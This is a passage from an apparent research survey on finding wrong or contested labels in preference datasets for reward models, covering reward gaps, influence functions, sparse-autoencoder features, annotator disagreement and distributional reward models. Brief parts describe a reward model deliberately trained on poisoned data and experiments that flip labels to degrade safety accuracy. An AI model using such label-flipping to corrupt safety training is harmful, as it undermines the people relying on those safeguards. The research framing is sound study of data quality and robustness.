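| How to study efficiently for a test | Remarks that this is a tough one | Gives a paragraph of sensible advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Offers an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

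The standard deviation on its own is a poor guide to ambiguity, because it was lowest for pairs in the middle of the range and rose towards both extremes, so it needs to be compared with the mean. In the studying example, the mean is almost eight standard deviations below zero, so the models agree on the direction and differ only on the size. In the running example, the mean is about a hundredth of a standard deviation from zero, so the ten models were almost certainly split on the direction.

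To check the gaps, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, then sorted the pairs by mean gap into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched the recorded ones for 16.4 percent of the lowest group, 54.4 percent of the group nearest zero and 95.6 percent of the highest. They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths improved the results. A later version of the work, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), calls the lowest 20 percent "incorrect", the next 20 percent "ambiguous" and the rest "correct".

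The training results would look much the same if every label accurately recorded the annotator's preference. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer longer answers and 30 percent prefer shorter ones. The ten models learn the majority preference and give a negative gap to every label from the minority. A new model trained only on the minority's labels learns to prefer short answers and matches 30 percent of held-out labels. If those labels are flipped first, it learns to prefer long answers and matches 70 percent. Selecting labels that contradict a model and reversing them amounts to training on that model's predictions, which will work whenever the model predicts the majority well.

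The GPT-4 comparison is better evidence because it adds a second opinion. The studying example also looks like a plain error. But the 84 percent disagreement rate applies only to the 500 most extreme validation pairs, and GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' preferences, so the result doesn't justify calling a fifth of HH-RLHF's labels incorrect.

The share of negative gaps also depends on the model, since it is the share of recorded choices that the model gets wrong. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of four reward models on the same 2,312 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. Those accuracies imply negative gaps on 38 and 36 percent of pairs for two recent Skywork models, and on 47 percent for Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety. The share was only 26 percent for the fourth model, which other researchers had deliberately trained on 10 percent poisoned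 data. Treating negative gaps as a count of label errors would therefore give the lowest error estimate with the poisoned model.

### Strongly negative gaps and gaps near zero

A strongly negative reward gap means that the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. In representation space, this corresponds to a labeled pair deep inside the opposite cluster. A gap near zero means that the model scores the two responses about equally. This corresponds to a pair in the region where the clusters overlap, and it gives almost no evidence about whether the label is right.

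The reward gap alone doesn't show why two responses score similarly. The gap is w · v, where v is the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's. Suppose v has two entries, one for extra sympathy and one for extra practical advice, and the model weights them equally. If v is (0.1, −0.1) for the grey cat's names and (3, −3) for the wedding replies, both gaps are zero, but the second vector is thirty times as long. The cat names have nearly the same representation, while the wedding replies differ greatly in ways that cancel out in the reward. The length of v can therefore help separate near-ties from pairs that might be contested.

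### Turning a gap into a probability

The flip formula from the discussion of overlap converts a gap into the chance that a label is wrong, given the flip rate. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this repeatedly while a language model trains. Let p be the model's current probability for the recorded choice and η the annotator's reliability, the chance that a label from that annotator is right. The probability that this particular label is right is

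w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

With η = 1 − e, the quantity 1 − w is exactly the earlier chance of a flip. For each batch of pairs, RE-PO computes w and trains on a blend of the two possible labels:

loss = −w · log p − (1 − w) · log(1 − p)

It then moves each annotator's η a little towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to estimate hidden quantities by alternating between guessing them and refitting the model.

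The table shows the effect on a DPO-style loss with η = 0.9. "Pull" is the size of the gradient towards the recorded choice:

| Reward gap | Probability the label is right, w | Ordinary pull | RE-PO pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| −6 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

RE-PO gives almost no weight to the labels that look most wrong, which have the largest effect in ordinary training. When the reward gap is zero, w equals the base rate of 0.90.

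RE-PO reduces the influence of a suspect label but never trains against it, as long as it computes w from the model's current predictions, as it does in Cao and colleagues' batch-by-batch algorithm. The pull equals w − p, which is always positive when η is above one half. The formula therefore doesn't support their argument that a weight near zero reverses the direction of training, towards the preference they take to be true. Reducing a suspect label's influence seems safer than flipping it, since the label may be right.

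In their clearest example, the prompt asks for the topic of a text as a single number from 1 to 14, with nothing else. Both responses give the right number, 13, for a film. The rejected one adds a short explanation, while the chosen one invents and answers a long series of further problems, several of them wrongly. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037. If η had stayed at its starting value of 0.9, that weight would correspond to a gap of about −5.5, close to the ten reward models' gap for the studying example.

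The resemblance arises because the main experiments use datasets without annotator identities, so Cao and colleagues treat all labels as coming from one annotator. With a single η, ranking labels by w is the same as ranking them by gap. Annotator identities add information. At a gap of −3, a label from an annotator with reliability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.83, while one from an annotator with reliability 0.6 gets 0.07.

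On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral model trained with DPO from 28.5 to 35.5 percent. The gain depends on the initial value of η. A value of 0.9 gave 35.5 percent, but 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 each gave about 31. With human labels from MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, the Mistral model's win rate rose from 28.8 to 31.8 percent and a Llama model's rose from 36.7 to 41.1.

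RE-PO assumes that each pair has one true preference and that any departure from it is an error. On MultiPref it rated most annotators as highly reliable and a minority as much less so. The less reliable annotators may have been careless, or they may have had consistent preferences that differed from the model's. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators often diverge on MultiPref pairs, so the second possibility is a serious one. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers true reliabilities if the model already matches the true preferences, an assumption much like the one Xu and colleagues needed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead to high confidence in wrong labels.

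### Influence on trusted pairs

An influence function checks a label against a set of pairs that the developer trusts. It estimates how the loss on the trusted pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply the standard formula to preference data:

influence of pair i = −(∇L_trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

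Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of pair i's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i estimates how the model's parameters would shift if pair i gained weight. Multiplying this by ∇L_trusted, the gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs, gives the resulting change in that loss. A positive value means the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set.

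The formula contains a neighbour comparison, which becomes visible when only the last layer of the reward model varies. There, the gradient of a pair's loss is −s · v, where v is the chosen-minus-rejected vector and s is the pull of an ordinary label, σ(−gap). The influence becomes

−s_i · Σ_j s_j · (v_jᵀ H⁻¹ v_i)

with the sum running over the trusted pairs j. Each trusted pair votes for the label if its vector points the same way as v_i, and against it if the vector points the opposite way. Votes count for more when the model currently gets either pair wrong.

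The mislabelled red-wine pair has a chosen-minus-rejected vector of (−2, −1), and a single trusted pair about grass stains has a vector of (2.1, 0.9). Their dot product is −5.1. If H is the identity matrix and the model gives a probability of 0.27 to the mistaken label and 0.73 to the trusted one, the influence is 0.73 × 0.27 × 5.1, or about +1.0. With the correct label, the red-wine vector is (2, 1), the pull falls from 0.73 to 0.27, and the influence is about −0.4. A near-tie has a short vector, so its influence is close to zero whichever label it has.

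Min and colleagues used more than the last layer. They fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B reward model with about 42 million trainable parameters, approximated H⁻¹ using dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. Processing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, compared with almost 29 for the method they built on.

They tested detection by adding two kinds of bias to samples of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For length bias, they made the longer response the chosen one in a fifth of the pairs, which flipped 6.56 percent of all labels. For sycophancy bias, they flipped 4.17 percent of labels to favour the response that two AI judges had rated as more flattering or agreeable. The trusted sets pointed the other way. One contained 2,629 pairs in which annotators had chosen the shorter response, and the other 171 pairs in which they had chosen the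 less sycophantic one. The table gives the AUROC for finding the flipped labels:

| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the recorded choice | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the trusted set | 0.576 | 0.560 |

Confidence in the recorded choice is σ(gap), so the second row ranks labels by reward gap. Entropy is highest when the gap is zero, so the third row tests the scalar version of overlap. Contradiction was a slightly better signal than overlap, but both were weak. The reward model had trained for four epochs on the flipped labels and could have learned much of the bias, which is one reason to use cross-fitting. Influence also had an advantage over the gap, because the trusted set provided information about which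 bias to look for.

For the two distance rows, Min and colleagues joined the activations of each training pair's chosen and rejected responses into one long vector and measured how far it lay from the trusted pairs. Mahalanobis distance measures this relative to the centre and spread of the whole trusted set. Both distances mainly measure whether a pair resembles the trusted ones, so an unusual topic can make a correct label look suspect. Neither counts whether nearby pairs carry conflicting labels, as the neighbour methods described earlier do. The low scores show that being far from trusted data is a poor sign of a bad label, but they don't test how well label conflict would have done.

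Even an AUROC of 0.800 produces many false alarms when flips are rare. At the threshold where influence finds 80 percent of the length flips, it also flags about a third of the other labels. A reviewer would have to check about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only 14 percent of those pairs would be injected flips.

### What the human check found

Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original HH-RLHF labels. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, re-judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and 100 random pairs. They did not see the recorded labels and could declare a tie.

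| Pairs | New annotators chose the other response | Agreed with the label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length bias | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for sycophancy bias | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is among the more direct evidence that any method can find bad labels in real preference data. Pairs flagged for length bias were 3.6 times as likely as random pairs to get the opposite verdict, while the ratio for sycophancy bias was only 1.7. Reversing all 100 length flags would have corrected 47 labels but made 38 worse, even though these pairs were the most extreme 0.7 percent of the data. Min and colleagues call the first column "mislabeled", but it records new judgements that differ from the old ones. They note that the chosen responses in the length-flagged pairs often contained factual mistakes, which suggests that many of the labels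 were wrong, but the count will also include some contested pairs.

The trusted set determines which labels look harmful. When Min and colleagues swapped the concise trusted set for one in which annotators had chosen the longer response, the AUROC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202. The ranking had nearly reversed, placing the injected flips among the most helpful labels. A trusted set drawn from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave an AUROC of 0.620. The trusted set's size mattered much less, and about 50 pairs were enough when they came from the right source.

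Retraining after flipping the flagged labels shows the same dependence. In the length experiment, flipping 9.84 percent of the labels raised accuracy on the concise set from 49.9 to 64.1 percent and lowered it on the verbose set from 44.9 to 38.1 percent. The flips changed which length the model favoured, but overall accuracy, weighted by set size, only went from about 47 to 49 percent, which is no better than guessing. In the sycophancy experiment, overall accuracy rose from about 64 to 70 percent, although on only 321 pairs. In both experiments, the test data included the trusted pairs used to choose which labels to flip.

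Another of their experiments shows that influence also flags labels that are not mistakes. They simulated an expert and a non-expert who scored responses for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted these qualities differently. For example, the expert slightly penalised verbosity, while the non-expert rewarded it. Influence identified the non-expert's labels that conflicted with the expert's, although every label the non-expert gave accurately reflected their own priorities. Adjusting the weights accordingly raised agreement between the two by 15.8 percent, whereas the same procedure with either distance baseline lowered it.

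### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Each entry in a hidden state usually mixes many unrelated signals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a much longer vector z in which most entries are zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps only the largest K entries. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ reproduces x as closely as possible. Because so few entries are available at a time, each one tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or an insult. Researchers call these entries features.

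In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use such features to find preference pairs that train a reward model to judge safety wrongly. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. They selected the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses, and kept the 32 that GPT-4o rated as most clearly about safety. A response's safety score is its activity on the safe features minus its activity on the unsafe ones, divided by its length in tokens. A pair's score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, which makes it a reward gap restricted to those 32 features.

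They removed the lowest-scoring pairs, retrained the reward models and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known better answers. Removing 4 percent of the pairs worked best:

| Pairs removed | Safety accuracy, 1B model | Safety accuracy, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30% | 94.86% |
| 4% at random | 92.97% | 94.32% |
| 4% by reward gap | 92.84% | 94.46% |
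| 4% by SAFER | 94.20% | 96.46% |

Removing pairs by reward gap did no better than removing them at random. SAFER's gains are fairly small, given that the 1B model's score varied between 91.2 and 93.0 percent across different rates of random removal. But SAFER scored higher than both alternatives at every rate tested. Removing more than 4 percent of pairs didn't help further. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger cuts also discard rare boundary cases that the model learns from. Nobody re-read the removed pairs, so the results don't show how many had wrong labels.

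Deliberately flipping labels gave a clearer result. Flipping the 0.5 percent of pairs with the highest safety scores, roughly 500 labels, cut the 1B model's safety accuracy from 92.3 to 83.1 percent. Flipping 5 percent cut it to 71.8 percent and left accuracy on ordinary chat intact. When labels were selected by reward gap instead, safety accuracy fell to 77.7 percent and chat accuracy fell from 89.4 to 57.5 percent. The reward gap identifies pairs the model is confident about for any reason, while the features identify pairs that matter for one purpose, which someone has to choose, as with a trusted set. If an annotator preferred a frank answer to a cautious refusal, SAFER would tend to score the label low whether the annotator chose carelessly or carefully.

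*Preference Instability in Reward Models* makes a stronger claim for sparse features. In pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, GPT-4o rewords both responses without changing their meaning, concentrating on the words that affect the score most. It does this up to 15 times, stopping if the model's preference reverses. The preference reversed for 31 to 53 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs, depending on the model. The paper then uses a small classifier to distinguish the original pairs from the reworded ones that reversed the preference, based on the absolute difference between the two responses' features. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.59 with raw hidden states, and above 0.98 for all four reward models with sparse features.

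The difference is surprising because an autoencoder computes its features from the same hidden states and can't add information to them. The order of operations may explain part of it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes averaging the raw hidden states over all the tokens in a response, while in the sparse version the autoencoder processes each token before the averaging. A feature that responds to a single odd word is much easier to detect after averaging than a faint signal spread over thousands of entries in the hidden state. A classifier that processed the raw states token by token might close some of the gap.

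The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting style. When Claude did the rewording instead, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.90 and accuracy from 95 to 73 percent, still well above the results for the raw states. More fundamentally, the experiment detects instability in the reward model, not in annotators' labels, because it assumes that people's preferences stay the same throughout. The classifier also uses the absolute difference, so it loses the information about which response the label favours.

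The finding still matters to the search for bad labels. A negative gap can come from a brittle model, so a developer should reword both responses and score them again before trusting it. A gap that stays negative is better evidence against the label, though ordinary rewording will reverse fewer preferences than a search designed to reverse them. The result also suggests that some of the overlap in raw hidden states may disappear in a better representation, such as sparse features. Testing this would require running the neighbour search on those features, with labels that people have re-checked.

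### When neighbours overrule the reward model

A neighbour search can add information to the reward gap, for example when the reward model has missed a local pattern. Suppose most annotators prefer full answers, but consistently choose the shorter response in 200 pairs whose prompts ask for one sentence. A reward model that has learned only the general preference gives all 200 pairs a negative gap, and a filter based on the gap would remove them. If the representation includes the prompt, the 200 pairs lie close to one another and their labels agree, which is good evidence that the model is wrong.

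The other case is when the reward model has memorised a wrong label, so the pair's reward gap has turned positive. The pair's neighbours in a frozen model still contradict the label. Cross-fitted reward gaps can also expose a memorised error, but they require training several reward models.

It is unknown how often either situation arises in preference data. Min and colleagues compared influence with distance to trusted pairs, and Shi and colleagues compared sparse features with the reward gap, but neither tested label conflict among neighbours. Researchers could settle much of the question with a small experiment that divides pairs with equally negative gaps by whether their neighbours support the label, then has annotators judge both groups without seeing the labels. If the two groups contain the same share of errors, the neighbour search isn't worth running.

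## When annotators disagree for reasons

New annotators rejected 47 of the 100 labels that Min and colleagues had flagged for length bias, but the original annotators may have chosen some of those 47 carefully. How often annotators choose a rejected label carefully depends on why people disagree, and researchers hold two very different views about that.

### Dissent as error

On one view, one response is usually better, and people who pick the other have missed something. Code is the clearest case, because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of opinion. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests AI annotators on pairs of answers to advanced programming problems. Each pair contains a known correct solution and an incorrect one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the annotators preferred the correct solution in only 26 to 42 percent of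 pairs. Because they all leaned towards GPT-4's wrong answers, a majority vote among them would probably have made the labels worse. Letting them run code raised one annotator's score from 31 to 71 percent and another's from 38 to 72.

Human data also gives this view some support. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed almost unanimously after discussing a comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models improved on every benchmark when trained on pairs with verified labels and clear annotation rules.

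Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe the usual remedies for disagreement under this view: taking a majority vote, having annotators discuss each case until they agree on a label, or setting aside the items with the lowest agreement. Each remedy assumes that an item has one true label and that disagreement obscures it.

### Dissent as information

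*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) rejects the assumption that each item has one correct label. It argues that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and is most closely related to consensus. It proposes "crowd truth" instead, in which many people label the same item and the spread of their answers measures the range of reasonable interpretations.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a more moderate case. Plank defines human label variation as plausible variation between annotators, and counts slips of attention separately as errors. Two views can often both hold, although the word "disagreement" suggests they can't. If someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and the friend says "I'm just mad at my agent," one annotator might reasonably take this as a yes and another as a no. Plank objects to discarding low-agreement items because doing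 so wastes data, and cites evidence that training only on high-agreement items can produce worse models.

This view has become common in annotation research. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed work published at seven venues between 2020 and 2025 and called the pursuit of a single correct label a "consensus trap".

Aroyo and Welty's version goes too far for code. If truth were mostly a matter of consensus, AI annotators who agreed that a broken program worked would be right. Plank's version avoids this problem by allowing for errors, but Plank lists distinguishing errors from real variation as an open challenge.

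### A spectrum of tasks

Kraus and Kroll try to reconcile the two views by asking how subjective a task is. They borrow a scale that Potter and Levine-Donnerstein proposed in 1999:

| Kind of task | Example | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest content | Counting how often a name appears in a document | Noise to minimise |
| Latent pattern | Saying what an ambiguous image shows | Some reasonable disagreement to keep |
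| Latent projective | Identifying sexist or political language | Information to keep and analyse |

They add that even the most subjective tasks produce some careless answers, so keeping every label is also a mistake. High agreement can also be misleading. They describe how UCLA researchers wrote such strict rules for rating television violence that annotators agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

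Preference data are hard to place on this scale because a single dataset covers all three kinds of task, and a single pair can too. Suppose two answers about a tax deadline differ in the date, the length and the tone. The date has a right answer, unlike the tone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* divides its verified data pair by pair into objective preferences and potentially controversial ones, but its curators still kept finding pairs that trained annotators couldn't settle with confidence. Dividing the data more finely requires identifying the reason for each disagreement.

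### What people disagreed about in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree. Most public datasets include only the combined label for each pair, but the study's researchers obtained and released the individual annotations for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored about 2,000 HelpSteer2 pairs that the original release had left out because annotators disagreed too much.

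A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator called a tie or had only a slight preference. This definition covered 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each. The table gives the share of diverging pairs in which each cause appeared:

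| Cause | What divides annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Task underspecification | Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Two ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
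| Safety | Whether a request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, annotators split between a 356-word and a 53-word answer about whether gold or silver makes a better gift. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes what such a server is like and the other displays a command prompt for the user's input, and both are fair readings of the request.

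A diverging pair can have more than one cause. The percentages in each column add up to about 160, so the average pair has about 1.6 causes. Factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75 percent of the disagreements. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error.

That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators for their reasons, and a difference in length can lead to disagreement in more than one way. Some people like detail, but long answers are also harder to check. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tests six features of a text as predictors of disagreement among human coders. Only length was significant, with more disagreement on longer texts. But *Tracing How Annotators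 Think* (2025) followed annotators' reading with a mouse-tracking interface and found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more, so skimming may not be the main reason that long answers divide people.

The "errors" row refers to mistakes in the responses, not in the labels. A factual mistake can divide annotators because some of them miss it or because they differ on how much it matters. Only annotators who miss it have given a wrong label. The samples were small, so the 14 and 24 percent figures could each be off by about ten points. Nobody repeated a judgement, so the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues implies that we can't tell from the votes which disagreements would last.

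### A small reward gap finds ties, not disputes

If contested pairs lie where the two classes overlap, a reward model should score their responses about equally. *Diverging Preferences* tests this directly. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and, on 500 held-out pairs, ranked pairs by |r_A − r_B|, with the smallest gap as the strongest sign of a dispute. They then measured how well this ranking identified pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. They ran the same test on MultiPref with two large public reward models:

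| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression on ratings, combined | – | 0.488 |
| Regression on ratings, every annotator's | – | 0.481 |
| Skywork, 27B | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron, 70B | 0.400 | – |

All of these are slightly worse than guessing. For Nemotron, a *large* gap would have been the better sign of a dispute, with an AUROC of 0.60.

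Majority voting is one reason for the misplaced confidence. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer the longer response in some class of pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on single votes learns a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, between the longer and shorter responses. If the developer instead labels each pair by the majority of three votes, the longer response wins 78 percent of the time and the gap grows to 1.3. With five votes per pair, it wins 84 percent of the time and the gap is 1.6. The gap grows without limit as the number of votes increases, although 30 percent of annotators still prefer the shorter response.

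This can't be the whole explanation, because training on every annotator's label did no better. The average gaps point to another reason. For the HelpSteer2 regression model trained on combined ratings, they were:

| Type of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a preference | 1.57 |
| Annotators significantly prefer opposite responses | 1.34 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Annotators agree on a tie | 0.86 |

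Pairs that annotators agree are tied have the smallest gaps. Like the cat names, the responses in these pairs differ too little to produce a large gap. Responses that split annotators tend to differ noticeably in length, format or willingness to answer. Such differences cancel out in the reward in the invented wedding example, but this seems rare in real contested pairs.

The minority's labels on contested pairs will therefore often have clearly negative gaps, as misclicks do. A filter that removes labels with strongly negative gaps will remove many of these minority labels, while a filter aimed at the overlap will mostly select near-ties. The test covers only the score, which is one direction in representation space. It doesn't show whether labels conflict more among a contested pair's neighbours in the full space.

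AI judges are as decisive as reward models. A language model asked to compare the MultiPref responses named a winner in 73.8 percent of diverging pairs and 73.1 percent of pairs with an agreed preference.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and random lapses in judgement. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the alternatives:

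Borda(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes that the data compare every pair of responses equally often and that the model can give each response any score.

Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which does serious harm to the students who need it.

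Putting numbers on a version with three responses shows how this affects individual labels. Response A gives essay advice, B gives an overview that mentions the grant, and C is a guide to the grant alone. Well-off students, 60 percent of users, rank them A, B, C. Low-income students, the other 40 percent, rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes a mistake. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to unlimited data from these users gives B a score 0.3 above A, and A a score 1.2 above C:

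| Comparison | Users who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model favours the overview over the essay advice because nobody ranks the overview last, even though 60 percent of users prefer the essay advice. The labels that record this majority preference all have a reward gap of −0.3. The labels that look most suspicious have a gap of −1.2 and come from low-income students who chose the grant guide over the essay advice. A developer who deleted the labels with the lowest gaps would delete these students' labels first.

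### Reward models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a distribution. In their mean-variance model, each response has a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss when an annotator chooses A over B is

−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which plays the part that the sigmoid plays in Bradley-Terry. They summarise the result as the share of reward variation that the text explains:

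r² = variance of μ across responses / (that variance + average σ²)

They tested this on HH-RLHF, whose two halves have different instructions. The r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half. It was only 0.53 when they trained the model on both halves without marking which half each example came from, so the method detected that the data mixed two objectives.

A second version, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of reward values, helped with safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response for 25 percent of these prompts. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted distribution cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

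However, the variance can't be used to tell careless labels from lasting differences of taste. Both raise σ, because Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count noisy decisions as hidden context.

Forced choices also say little about σ, since responses with equal means split the vote evenly whether σ is tiny, as for the cat names, or large, as for the wedding replies. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a related problem, which is that multiplying every μ and σ by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They fix the scale by also asking whether a response clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the values that Φ turns into the shares of people who say yes, then

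σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84 percent of people say a response clears the low bar while 50 percent say it clears the high one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so σ is 2 and μ is 1. Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets with diverging preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But they generate the yes-or-no answers by applying cut-offs to a single score per response, which comes from another reward model or a judge. These answers contain no direct information about how much people differ, so the resulting σ may not measure human disagreement.

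*Diverging Preferences* gets more information from the annotators themselves, by using their ties and strengths of preference. Its mean-variance model treats the difference in reward as

r_A − r_B ~ Normal( μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B )

where ρ allows for annotators judging similar responses alike, and rises with the share who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted shares to the annotators' actual answers. If the means are equal and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts 90 percent ties. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20 percent ties and 45 percent significant preferences, divided evenly between the responses. Unlike forced choices, these answers distinguish the cat names from the wedding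 replies.

To find disputes, the researchers compute

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

and treat low values as signs of disagreement, choosing λ on a separate set of pairs. Their other model, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive a response is by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
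|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, forced choices only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, with ties and strengths | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classification of ratings | – | 0.648 |

These results beat the reward gap but are still weak. Suppose the scores of contested pairs and of other pairs follow two bell curves of equal width and, as in HelpSteer2, 15 percent of pairs are strongly contested. With an AUROC of 0.648, if a developer flagged the tenth of the data that looks most divisive, only about 30 percent of the flagged pairs would be contested. To find 80 percent of the contested pairs, the developer would have to flag almost two thirds of the dataset. The models also have to be trained on individual votes, so they can extend repeated annotation to new pairs but can't replace it.

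The extreme cases may be good enough to find problems in a benchmark. WildBench is a set of real user requests on which AI judges compare models. The researchers used the classification model to rank its prompts by divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time.

### Disagreement predicted from frozen representations

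The work closest to using overlap is *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026), which freezes a reward model, takes the last token's hidden state for each response, and trains a small network to generate rewards that fit that state. The network starts from random noise and refines it step by step, so each run can end at a different reward. Together, 32 runs give a distribution that can take any shape, including one with separate peaks for people who love a response and people who hate it.

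Such a network can learn two peaks only if responses with similar hidden states received different scores in training. It is therefore a learned measure of overlap, although for single responses instead of pairs. Wang and colleagues compared its output with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, and counted how often the generated rewards fell into separate regions:

| Human ratings of a response | Separate peaks, helpfulness | Separate peaks, correctness |
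|---|---|---|
| Within one point of each other | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

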